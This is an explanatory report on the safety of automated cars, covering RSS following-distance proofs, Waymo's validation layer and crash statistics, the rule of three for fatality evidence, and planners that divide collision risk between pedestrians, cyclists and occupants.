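| Control barrier function | How quickly they can reduce the margin | Fast in the car, but a suitable formula is hard to find for complicated scenes |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | The set $W$ of movements they might make | Exact only with few variables; neural approximations go further but need checking |

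If engineers allow for every physically possible movement, all three methods have the same difficulty as a proof about the policy itself, and the car has to wait until the adult leaves the kerb.

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) specifies which mistakes by other people a car has to allow for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for the worst that everybody else could do would be unable to drive, so human drivers make reasonable assumptions about what others will do, and RSS expresses those assumptions as formulas.

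Take a car following another in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes at $b_{\text{front}}$. The rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $t$, then brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

$$d = v_r t + \frac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v_r+at)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

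or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\text{own}}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\text{front}}$ is 8 m/s². Then

$$d = 6.7 + 0.25 + 25.92 - 11.22 \approx 21.6 \text{ m}$$

(The similarity to the 21.7 m stopping distance at the crossing is a coincidence.) Whenever the gap falls below $d$, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time and must then brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for movement along the lane.

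If engineers assume that the front driver will brake at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap falls to 17.9 m, even though the automated car hasn't changed. The new proof is as valid as the old one, but its guarantee doesn't hold if the front driver brakes at 8 m/s². The automated car could then hit the car in front at 5.5 m/s (12 mph). It might still avoid a collision by doing better than the formula requires. If it doesn't accelerate before braking, and brakes at 6 m/s², it stops with about 7 m to spare.

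The automated car cannot know how hard the driver in front will brake. If engineers assume the front car could stop instantly, the following gap grows to 32.9 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set values such as the assumed braking rate. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

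### Pedestrians in RSS

For pedestrians, RSS needs assumptions about how they move and who has priority. The behaviour a car must allow for is often called "reasonably foreseeable", but somebody has to choose where reasonable ends, because no measurement can determine it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a person standing on a residential street. They assume the person might start walking in any direction, accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, and then slow at the same rate. The person covers 25 cm while speeding up and another 25 cm while stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of radius 50 cm.

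This assumes that the pedestrian notices the danger within half a second and stops. A car travelling at 13.4 m/s could pass 60 cm from somebody and still satisfy the condition, although an adult walking at 1.4 m/s covers 60 cm in less than half a second. A child chasing a ball may not stop at all. Another example, of a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, also seems to contain an error. It gives a safe distance of roughly 15 m, but its stated values produce about 5 m.

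Priority makes an even larger difference. If a pedestrian at a crossing faces a red light, RSS lets the car continue at normal speed on the assumption that they will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the car must brake if it is far enough away to stop. If it is too close to stop and hits the pedestrian, the car is not responsible under RSS.

At the example crossing, which has no light, the type of road determines who has priority. With the RSS values above, the car needs 32.9 m to stop, so if the adult has priority, it must start braking at least that far away. If the car has priority, it can hold its speed. An adult who then steps out 15 m ahead could be hit at 20 mph even if the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the car would have broken no rule.

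RSS defines responsibility in a clear and checkable way, which is useful after a crash. But it doesn't predict how many people will be hurt. If cars had priority in both invented towns, a company could follow RSS perfectly in each and still hit far more people in one than in the other.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's safety layer is the best known on public roads. In a December 2025 blog post, Waymo called it a "separate and rigorous" layer that verifies the paths its generative model produces. In an August 2026 post, Waymo called it "independent" and a "hard backstop", but also "AI-based". The layer's checks use techniques including reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

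It is unclear how independent the validation layer is of the driving policy. According to Waymo's December post, one part of its foundation model, the World Decoder, predicts what other road users will do, generates paths for the car and produces signals for validating those paths. The post also says the software in the car mirrors the foundation model's structure. If the layer relies heavily on those validation signals, a wrong prediction about the adult at the kerb could lead the policy to choose a dangerous path and the layer to approve it. Waymo does not say how much the layer relies on those signals or what other information it uses.

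Shared errors matter because the benefit of a second check comes from multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 encounters and the layer misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million encounters. If a tenth of the policy's errors come from a misjudgement that the layer shares, the rate is about one in 100,000, or 100 times higher. (All these numbers are invented.)

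Using AI also limits what Waymo could prove. A formula for stopping distance is easy to verify, but a network that judges whether an adult is about to step out has the same verification problems as the policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) presents a learned filter for robots that work from camera images, and acknowledges that its learned components rule out formal guarantees. Wan and colleagues find that a learned check is only as reliable as its ability to generalise beyond its training data. Waymo doesn't claim a formal proof for the layer and doesn't say in its posts which checks are fixed formulas.

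There are still good reasons to use learning in the safety layer, because a layer that detects only that an object is standing at the kerb has to stop the car for everybody or assume that nobody will step out. Bansal and colleagues say that safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverified machine-learning outputs, but they argue for allowing some of them. Their own layer uses lane positions detected by a neural network, under conditions meant to ensure that errors in those positions cannot undermine the guarantee about obstacles. A company that wants to use predictions about pedestrians would find such conditions harder to meet, because whether the car hits someone depends heavily on those predictions.

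### Hard braking and blocked roads

A safety layer that intervenes late has to brake hard, which can endanger people in the cars behind, as in the earlier example of a driver following by one second. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how the danger can grow along a line of cars, because each driver's delay adds to the delays ahead of it. If every driver takes 1.5 s to respond to the car directly ahead, the third driver back starts braking 4.5 s after the automated car.

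RSS mostly leaves this problem to the drivers behind. Braking at up to $b_{\text{front}}$ counts as a proper response however closely somebody is following. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reason that if the front car also had to speed up for a driver approaching fast from behind, it could face contradictory instructions when the car ahead braked. RSS does require a car to avoid a collision that somebody else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

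Simulations that use the Intelligent Driver Model can hide the risk of a rear-end collision when a car brakes. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) tested how a simulated driver responds when the car in front brakes. A pilot with the model's default settings produced no collisions because the simulated drivers kept such large gaps. For the main experiment, with 4,200 braking events, the researchers varied the drivers from timid to aggressive.

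Switching between the policy and the layer can also make the ride rough. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most safety filters (another name for these layers) either leave an action unchanged or intervene fully. Oh and colleagues describe "chattering", in which a policy keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), Yan, Cui and colleagues say that switching between different kinds of controller commonly causes abrupt changes. They instead use a safe-distance rule to choose among several learned networks.

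Defenders of safety layers answer that a good one intervenes early enough to brake gently. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compared a shield with an ordinary automatic emergency brake in a simulated scene, randomizing the pedestrians' positions and movements 20 times. In the case it illustrates, the shield slowed the car earlier and more gently, but one case doesn't establish how often that happens. A shield that acts early will also slow the car for people who never step into the road.

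A car can get stuck even when no one around it is moving, because the safety layer's corrections can cancel out the policy's commands to advance. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this effect in a simple mathematical system that should always return to a target point. With a barrier-function filter, the system could also come to rest at two other points, one of which attracted it from a range of starting positions. Training the controller together with the filter removed both points.

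At a junction, a similar conflict could leave a car blocking traffic while somebody stands at the kerb talking. The result for other road users is the same as in the freezing-robot problem, but there the cause is software wrongly predicting that people won't make room. Training might help if a safe way forward exists, but not if the layer's assumptions rule out every way forward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore reject some overcautious rules, such as one that lets a car change lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust. Waymo doesn't say in either post how often its layer overrules the policy, or how often that leads to hard braking or a blocked road.

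### Policies that lean on the check

A safety layer can also change what the policy learns. If the layer brakes during training whenever the car gets too close to somebody in the road, the car never hits anyone, however fast it approaches. Under the made-up reward for the crossing, each intervention loses only a little comfort and progress, so training does little to teach the policy to slow down early. If the layer later fails to detect an adult, the policy may not slow the car in time either.

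Li and colleagues measured this by switching the filter off. They trained driving policies in a simulator with obstacles on the road, using a filter that combined barrier functions with short-term predictions of the car's path. They then counted how often each policy reached its destination safely without the filter:

| Training method | Actions the filter corrected | Safe runs with the filter off |
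|---|---|---|
| Reward only, after copying demonstrations | 37.1% | 42% |
| Copying demonstrations only | 3.3% | 70% |
| Cal-QL, an existing reinforcement-learning method | 5.3% | 88% |
| Gaussian-DSAC, another existing method | 2.7% | 96% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.7% | 100% |

The first policy clearly depended on its filter, but a low correction rate doesn't show that a policy can drive safely without one. The policy that only copied demonstrations needed fewer corrections than the Cal-QL policy, yet it failed two and a half times as often without the filter. A company that reported only how rarely its safety layer intervened could therefore make the policy seem safer on its own than it is.

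Li and colleagues reduced the policy's dependence on the filter in two main ways. When the filter corrected an action, they trained the policy to propose the corrected action. They also trained a second network to predict how much correction each action would lead to later, and steered the policy away from actions for which it predicted a lot. Without the training on corrected actions, the correction rate rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, and safe runs fell to 86%.

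The policy got its perfect score on the same 20 road layouts it was trained on. The researchers also tested a real unmanned vehicle on a corner with two obstacles that it had not encountered in training. Their policy succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with the filter off, while a conventional controller that enforced the barrier condition succeeded in 17. At least one of the controller's failures was a collision, so a car that enforces the condition can still hit something when the real vehicle differs from the model. None of these tests included a pedestrian deciding whether to cross.

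A policy trained with a safety filter doesn't have to become dependent on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy learning to control a drifting car needed smaller corrections as training went on. Engineers can also reduce the policy's reward each time the filter corrects it, a technique that *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reviews. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with both a filter and a reward for staying away from the safety limit, and the robot could then avoid obstacles and climb stairs with no filter running.

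Other researchers question whether a policy's dependence on its filter is a problem if the filter is always on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a policy trained without its filter's corrections performed worse when the filter was added, and proposed more unsafe actions.

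Oh and colleagues give the strongest theoretical support for this position. They prove that a policy trained with a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could lead out of the largest safe set. They conclude that developers should train and deploy a policy with the most permissive safe filter available.

The theorem shows that safety filters don't have to make a policy worse. But it assumes that the filter accounts for everything that could happen after each action, and that the world's responses don't change over time. Neither assumption is reliable for pedestrians, whose behaviour may change as they get used to the cars. A filter based on their earlier behaviour could then be wrong when the policy has come to depend on it.

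## What miles on the road can show

A count of real crashes needs no model of human behavior, because the crashes involve real people, with any habits they have formed around automated cars. But fatal crashes are so rare that a company's cars have to travel an enormous distance before anyone can conclude much from the count, and the company changes the software along the way.

### The rule of three

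Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without killing anyone. It may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If the chance of a death is $\lambda$ in every mile, the chance of no deaths in $n$ miles is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, the fleet would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of driving that far without a death. Showing that a rate is below $\lambda$ therefore takes about $3/\lambda$ miles with no deaths.

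Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, estimated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Based on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

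The US rate is now almost the same. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). For pedestrians alone, Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, project 6,732 deaths in 2025, or 0.203 per 100 million miles. Repeating the calculation with these rates gives:

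| US deaths | Per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million | 8.8 billion |
| All, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million | 431 million | 8.7 billion |
| Pedestrians, 2025 | 0.203 | 1.48 billion | 2.34 billion | 47 billion |

If one death occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74. The last column is for a fleet assumed to be about as dangerous as human drivers. Such a fleet would have to cause about 96 deaths before anyone knew its death rate that precisely.

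Comparing pedestrian death rates requires more than five times as many miles as comparing overall death rates, because pedestrian deaths are rarer. At the recent pace of Waymo's Californian fleet, 33.3 million miles a quarter, the 272 million miles needed for all deaths would take about two years, and the 1.48 billion needed for pedestrian deaths would take about 11. The required distance also grows as human drivers get safer. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a provisional national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. That rate would raise the 272 million miles to 294 million, although the first half of the year usually has a lower rate than the second.

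*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then. Zero deaths over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. Waymo has driven much further since, but says it still cannot detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. It doesn't publish a separate rate for them.

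### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are common enough to count. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
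|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An injury, in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injury, in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| An injury, when vehicles collide at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| An injury, when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

(The counts in the first two rows are arithmetic from Waymo's percentages and differences. For pedestrians, Waymo's headline says 87 fewer, presumably because of rounding.)

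Seven crashes is a small number, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. If the 93 is treated as known, the exact Poisson interval for the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is 84% to 97%. Waymo does not give this interval, which is calculated here from the two counts.

The count of three serious crashes is less certain. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would reduce the 95% figure to 90%.

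Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and the Waymo is usually the car in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including six in which the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. But there is no sign that Waymos get hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues estimate that they get hit 40% less often per mile, though the estimate rests on 13 crashes and its uncertainty interval barely includes no difference.

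### Building the human benchmark

The estimate for human drivers starts with police records from the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts passenger vehicles in crashes, leaves out freeways, and divides the count by the miles that passenger vehicles drove.

It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes so that human drivers and a company's cars are compared on the same basis. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that has one crash every 100 miles is doing equally well, but would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with one in 200.

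Waymo then adjusts for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the company gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its own cars drive most.

The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so the human rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo acknowledges that this is a national figure and that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the 93 pedestrian crashes would become 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer. Waymo applies no correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its own cars.

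Waymo leaves crashes in which nothing touched its car out of its count, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This keeps its count consistent with the one from police records, but a car can cause a crash without being in it. Understanding AI describes one such crash, in which two other vehicles collided as one of them drove around a Waymo that had stopped on a freeway.

### The insurers' study

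The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published a separate comparison in July 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing the Waymo crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, rather than by adjusting the human figures. They read descriptions of 977 incidents involving Level 4 cars from various companies and discarded about a quarter, mostly because the incident was not on a public road, was not really a crash, or happened while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

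That left 64 crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, but counting every "maybe" biases the comparison against Waymo.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but about 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. By the same Poisson method as before, Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

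The study is also too small to show much about pedestrians or cyclists. It includes one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, which gives an estimated rate 76% lower than human drivers' rate, but the interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. It includes three crashes with cyclists, which give an estimated rate 19% higher than human drivers' rate, with an equally wide interval. Only Waymo's own, longer count shows a clear benefit for these groups.

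The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may also affect the institute's city figures.

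A harsh test is to compare Waymo's higher count of its own injuries with the institute's lower human rates. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 47% below the institute's human rate of 1.27. Its rate is 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that human drivers would not have reported. Waymo has the lower rate whichever method is used, but the size of the difference varies widely.

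### What other operators disclose

A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not how far the cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. According to Teoh and colleagues, other companies publish no mileage or only very limited figures. They found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in 2023), 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Without adequate mileage data, they couldn't calculate crash rates for any of these companies.

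A mileage total also isn't enough if it may include supervised miles, as Tesla's may, because outsiders then can't match it to the driverless crashes. Baidu announces its kilometres in China, where the American reporting order doesn't apply. For now, therefore, the statistical case for driverless cars covers only Waymo.

### Objections to the comparison

Empty cars lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, because they have nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is aboard, are down by about as much as injuries.

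Empty cars can't explain the pedestrian figure, since pedestrians are outside the car. But driving without riders exposes pedestrians to extra traffic. If 47.9% of Waymo's miles everywhere had no rider, as in California, Waymo carried riders for about 141 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 48 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance. Waymo's seven crashes are still 86% fewer.

Waymo's cars may also drive on easier roads. Nearly half of their crashes in the institute's study were on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the mileage data to show how much of the driving was on such streets, and Waymo's adjustment compares areas of a city, so it could miss a tendency to use quieter streets within an area. Waymo says its benchmark accounts for many driving conditions but not all. It can't adjust for time of day,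 for example, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than the average driver doesn't make a car "safe", and that comparing the car with how well a person could drive is just as legitimate. Waymo answers that a comparison with the average shows what its cars change on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober people drive. To compare its cars with an attentive driver, it uses its model of one, NIEON, in simulation. If careful drivers had half the average rate of pedestrian injury crashes, they would have had about 46 over the same distance, and Waymo's seven would still be 85% fewer.

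The concern that Waymo supplies the evidence about itself is harder to dismiss. Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed its methods, that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, and that NHTSA can act against a company that misreports crashes. The institute's study helps because it uses a different method and reaches a similar conclusion. But it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions, and two of its three authors have also worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such studies. An independent audit of the mileage and crash logs would be stronger evidence.

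Crash counts also leave out other harms. bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, citing TechCrunch, mentions about 20 reports of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses in Austin. The comparison would include these incidents only if somebody was hit, and it would also leave out an adult who gave up trying to cross the road.

### New software, cities and people

The record is strong evidence that the versions of the policy Waymo has used so far, taken together, injured far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers did in the same cities. Waymo counts all its software releases together. It says this is standard practice in vehicle safety research, and that splitting the miles would leave too few for each release. More than 80% of the miles date from 2025 or later, so the count mostly reflects recent versions.

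But a count that combines software releases can hide a bad one. If Waymo's newest software were no better than the average human driver and had driven the last 20 million miles, there would have been about 13 pedestrian injury crashes instead of seven. Waymo's headline figure would still be 86% fewer such crashes than human drivers.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a new release would need 8.7 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower, which would take between three and four weeks at the Californian pace. Showing that it is better than Waymo's existing record would take 116 million miles without such a crash, or more than ten months. A release exactly as good as its predecessors would have about three pedestrian injury crashes on average in that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance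 of passing the test. Waymo is therefore likely to replace a release before road data can reveal a modest decline. Waymo says it uses other methods to decide whether each release is ready, and does so before the software reaches the road.

The driving record is better evidence about new cities than it used to be. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. That is encouraging for the next large American city with similar weather. But none of the five areas gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

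People can also start to act differently while the policy stays the same. If pedestrians learned to rely on Waymo's cars and stepped out in front of them ten times as often, and injuries rose in proportion, the seven crashes would become 70, only 25% fewer than the benchmark. There is no sign of this in the record, but it would be hard to detect before injuries rose, because the rates are per mile of driving and nobody publishes how often people step out. Jackson and colleagues note that the US doesn't even have good national data on how far people walk.

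Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Researchers could then look for a rise in pedestrian crashes in one city or after one release, though with so few crashes they would notice only a large rise.

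## Risk to people outside the car

A crash rate shows how many people a fleet hurts per mile, but not who bears the risk. Two fleets can have the same rate even if one spreads the risk over everyone on the road and the other concentrates it on cyclists or on children near schools. Whenever an automated car chooses a path, it also sets how much risk each person nearby bears, usually without calculating that risk.

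### Probability times harm

Engineers can make that calculation explicit by defining risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. For person $i$ and a path $u$ that the car might take,

$$R_i(u) = p_i(u)\, H_i(u)$$

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner around this formula and later published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their harm $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on $\Delta v$, the change in speed that the collision would force on the person. If a car of mass $m_{\text{car}}$ hits a stationary pedestrian of mass $m$ at speed $v$, then

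$$\Delta v = \frac{m_{\text{car}}}{m_{\text{car}}+m}\,v, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v}}$$

A 2,000 kg car that hits a 70 kg adult at 13.4 m/s changes the adult's speed by 13 m/s and its own by less than 0.5 m/s. The researchers fitted the constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ to American crash records, separately for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that $H$ approximates the probability of a serious injury. The full formula also has a term for where the impact lands. With the invented values $c_0 = 5$ and $c_1 = 0.4$, the harm to the adult is 0.55 at 13.4 m/s and 0.08 at half that speed.

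The model does not use age or any other personal characteristic, because ethics committees have asked that cars not weigh one person's life against another's. This prevents the planner from sparing the young at the expense of the old, but it also means a frail 80-year-old gets no more room than a healthy adult, although the same impact would probably injure the 80-year-old more seriously.

The collision probability comes from a neural network, which predicts each person's most likely path and models the uncertainty around that path as a bell curve. This is a poor model of an adult at the kerb, because the adult will either stay there or cross. If the network predicts that the adult will be 1 m from the car's path, and the curve has a standard deviation of 30 cm, the chance that the adult is in the path is about 1 in 2,300. At 25 cm, it is about 1 in 32,000. A 5 cm difference in the assumed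 spread therefore changes the calculated risk by a factor of 14.

Planners that calculate risk don't always include the risk to bystanders. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes risk in motion planning as potential harm to the automated vehicle, and proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user.

### Dividing risk between people

Once a planner has a risk for each person, it needs a rule for comparing paths. Suppose an automated car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. It can pass close to the cyclist or move out towards the oncoming car. In the table, the risk is the number of collisions per million such manoeuvres times the harm in each (all invented):

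| Person | Pass close | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| Passenger | 0 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 |
| **Total** | **50** | **60** |

A planner that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist, who bears all of that risk. Its choice also depends on how many people are in the car. If the car is empty, the total for moving out is only 35, so the planner gives the cyclist more room. If there are four passengers and each occupant counts separately, the total for moving out is 135, and the cyclist is in more danger because the car is full.

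Geisslinger and colleagues include total risk in their planner but add two other rules. One of these, equal treatment, penalises differences in risk, averaged over every pair of people. The average difference is 33 for passing close and 10 for moving out, so this rule favours moving out. It would be a strange rule on its own, because a path that exposed all three people to an equal risk of 60 would score better than either.

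The worst-case rule, which the researchers trace to the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, regardless of probability. In the example it produces a tie, because the cyclist could suffer a harm of 0.5 either way. But if a lorry replaced the oncoming car and a head-on collision would do the passenger a harm of 0.7, the rule would favour passing close to the cyclist, even if the chance of hitting the lorry were one in a billion. Minimising the greatest *risk* would avoid this. In the original example it favours moving out, which makes the greatest risk 25 rather than 50.

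The planner adds up the scores from these rules, each with its own weight. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the rules equal weight in their tests, but the rules still had unequal influence because their scores differ in size. When the car passes close, the average risk is 0.000017 and the greatest harm is 0.5, about 30,000 times as large. The researchers therefore raise the harm to a power, which shrinks it. A power of about 15 would bring the two numbers to a similar size, and the choice of power determines how much the worst case counts.

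Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk, but they don't propose a value and say that society should decide it. If the limit in the example were 20 for any one person, both ways of overtaking would exceed it, and the car would have to stay behind the cyclist. The car could exceed the limit only if every available path did, and it would then choose by risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress. On many streets this limit may matter more than the other rules, because the car can often wait.

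The planner's most contentious rule discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. Each person $i$ has a responsibility $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the planner counts their risk $R_i$ as $(1-r_i)R_i$ in the total. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher $r_i$, and motor vehicles always get a small $r_i$ because of their mass and speed. One purpose is to deter people from exploiting the cars' caution, as in Millard-Ball's game of chicken. But the discount can deter only people who know about it, and it would also apply to a child who runs into the road. A planner that ignores age cannot treat the child more leniently than an adult.

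The printed formula also makes the discount too large, because it divides the total risk, but not the discount, by the number of people. With three people present, each person's risk has a weight of one third, so an $r_i$ of one half makes that weight negative, and the planner could improve its score by putting that person in more danger. This is presumably a slip, since the researchers say they designed the rule to prevent this. Dividing the discount by the number of people corrects it.

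Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenes against a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner put the automated car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but put others at clearly lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

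The planner's own model calculated these risks. When the researchers added up the harm from collisions in the simulation, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same with their planner as with the selfish one. They attribute the difference between calculated risk and simulated harm partly to the small number of collisions. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers could not test the responsibility rule. The results show that a planner can shift calculated risk away from bystanders while adding little risk for its passengers, but they do not yet show that fewer bystanders would get hurt.

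A learned policy usually contains no formula for dividing risk between people, but its reward still affects how that risk is divided. *DriveZero*, for example, uses a single collision penalty, which does not encourage the policy to leave a cyclist more room than a van.

### Speed near hidden pedestrians

All these rules add up the risks to people the car has detected. A child hidden behind a parked van has no predicted path, so the sum doesn't include the risk to that child.

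Suppose a child could run out 5 m ahead. The car has better brakes and faster software than in the crossing example, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 7 m/s². It can stop in time only if

$$0.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7} \le 5$$

which gives a maximum speed of 7.1 m/s, or 16 mph. Above that speed, the impact quickly becomes more severe:

| Speed before the child appears | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child |
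|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.3 m | stops |
| 15 mph | 4.6 m | stops |
| 17 mph | 5.6 m | 7 mph |
| 20 mph | 7.5 m | 13 mph |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 21 mph |
| 30 mph | 15.5 m | 27 mph |

At 30 mph, the car covers more than half of the 5 m before its brakes take effect. Even with no delay, it could not stop within that distance, because braking alone takes 12.8 m. The car's speed before it could detect the child therefore matters more than its response time.

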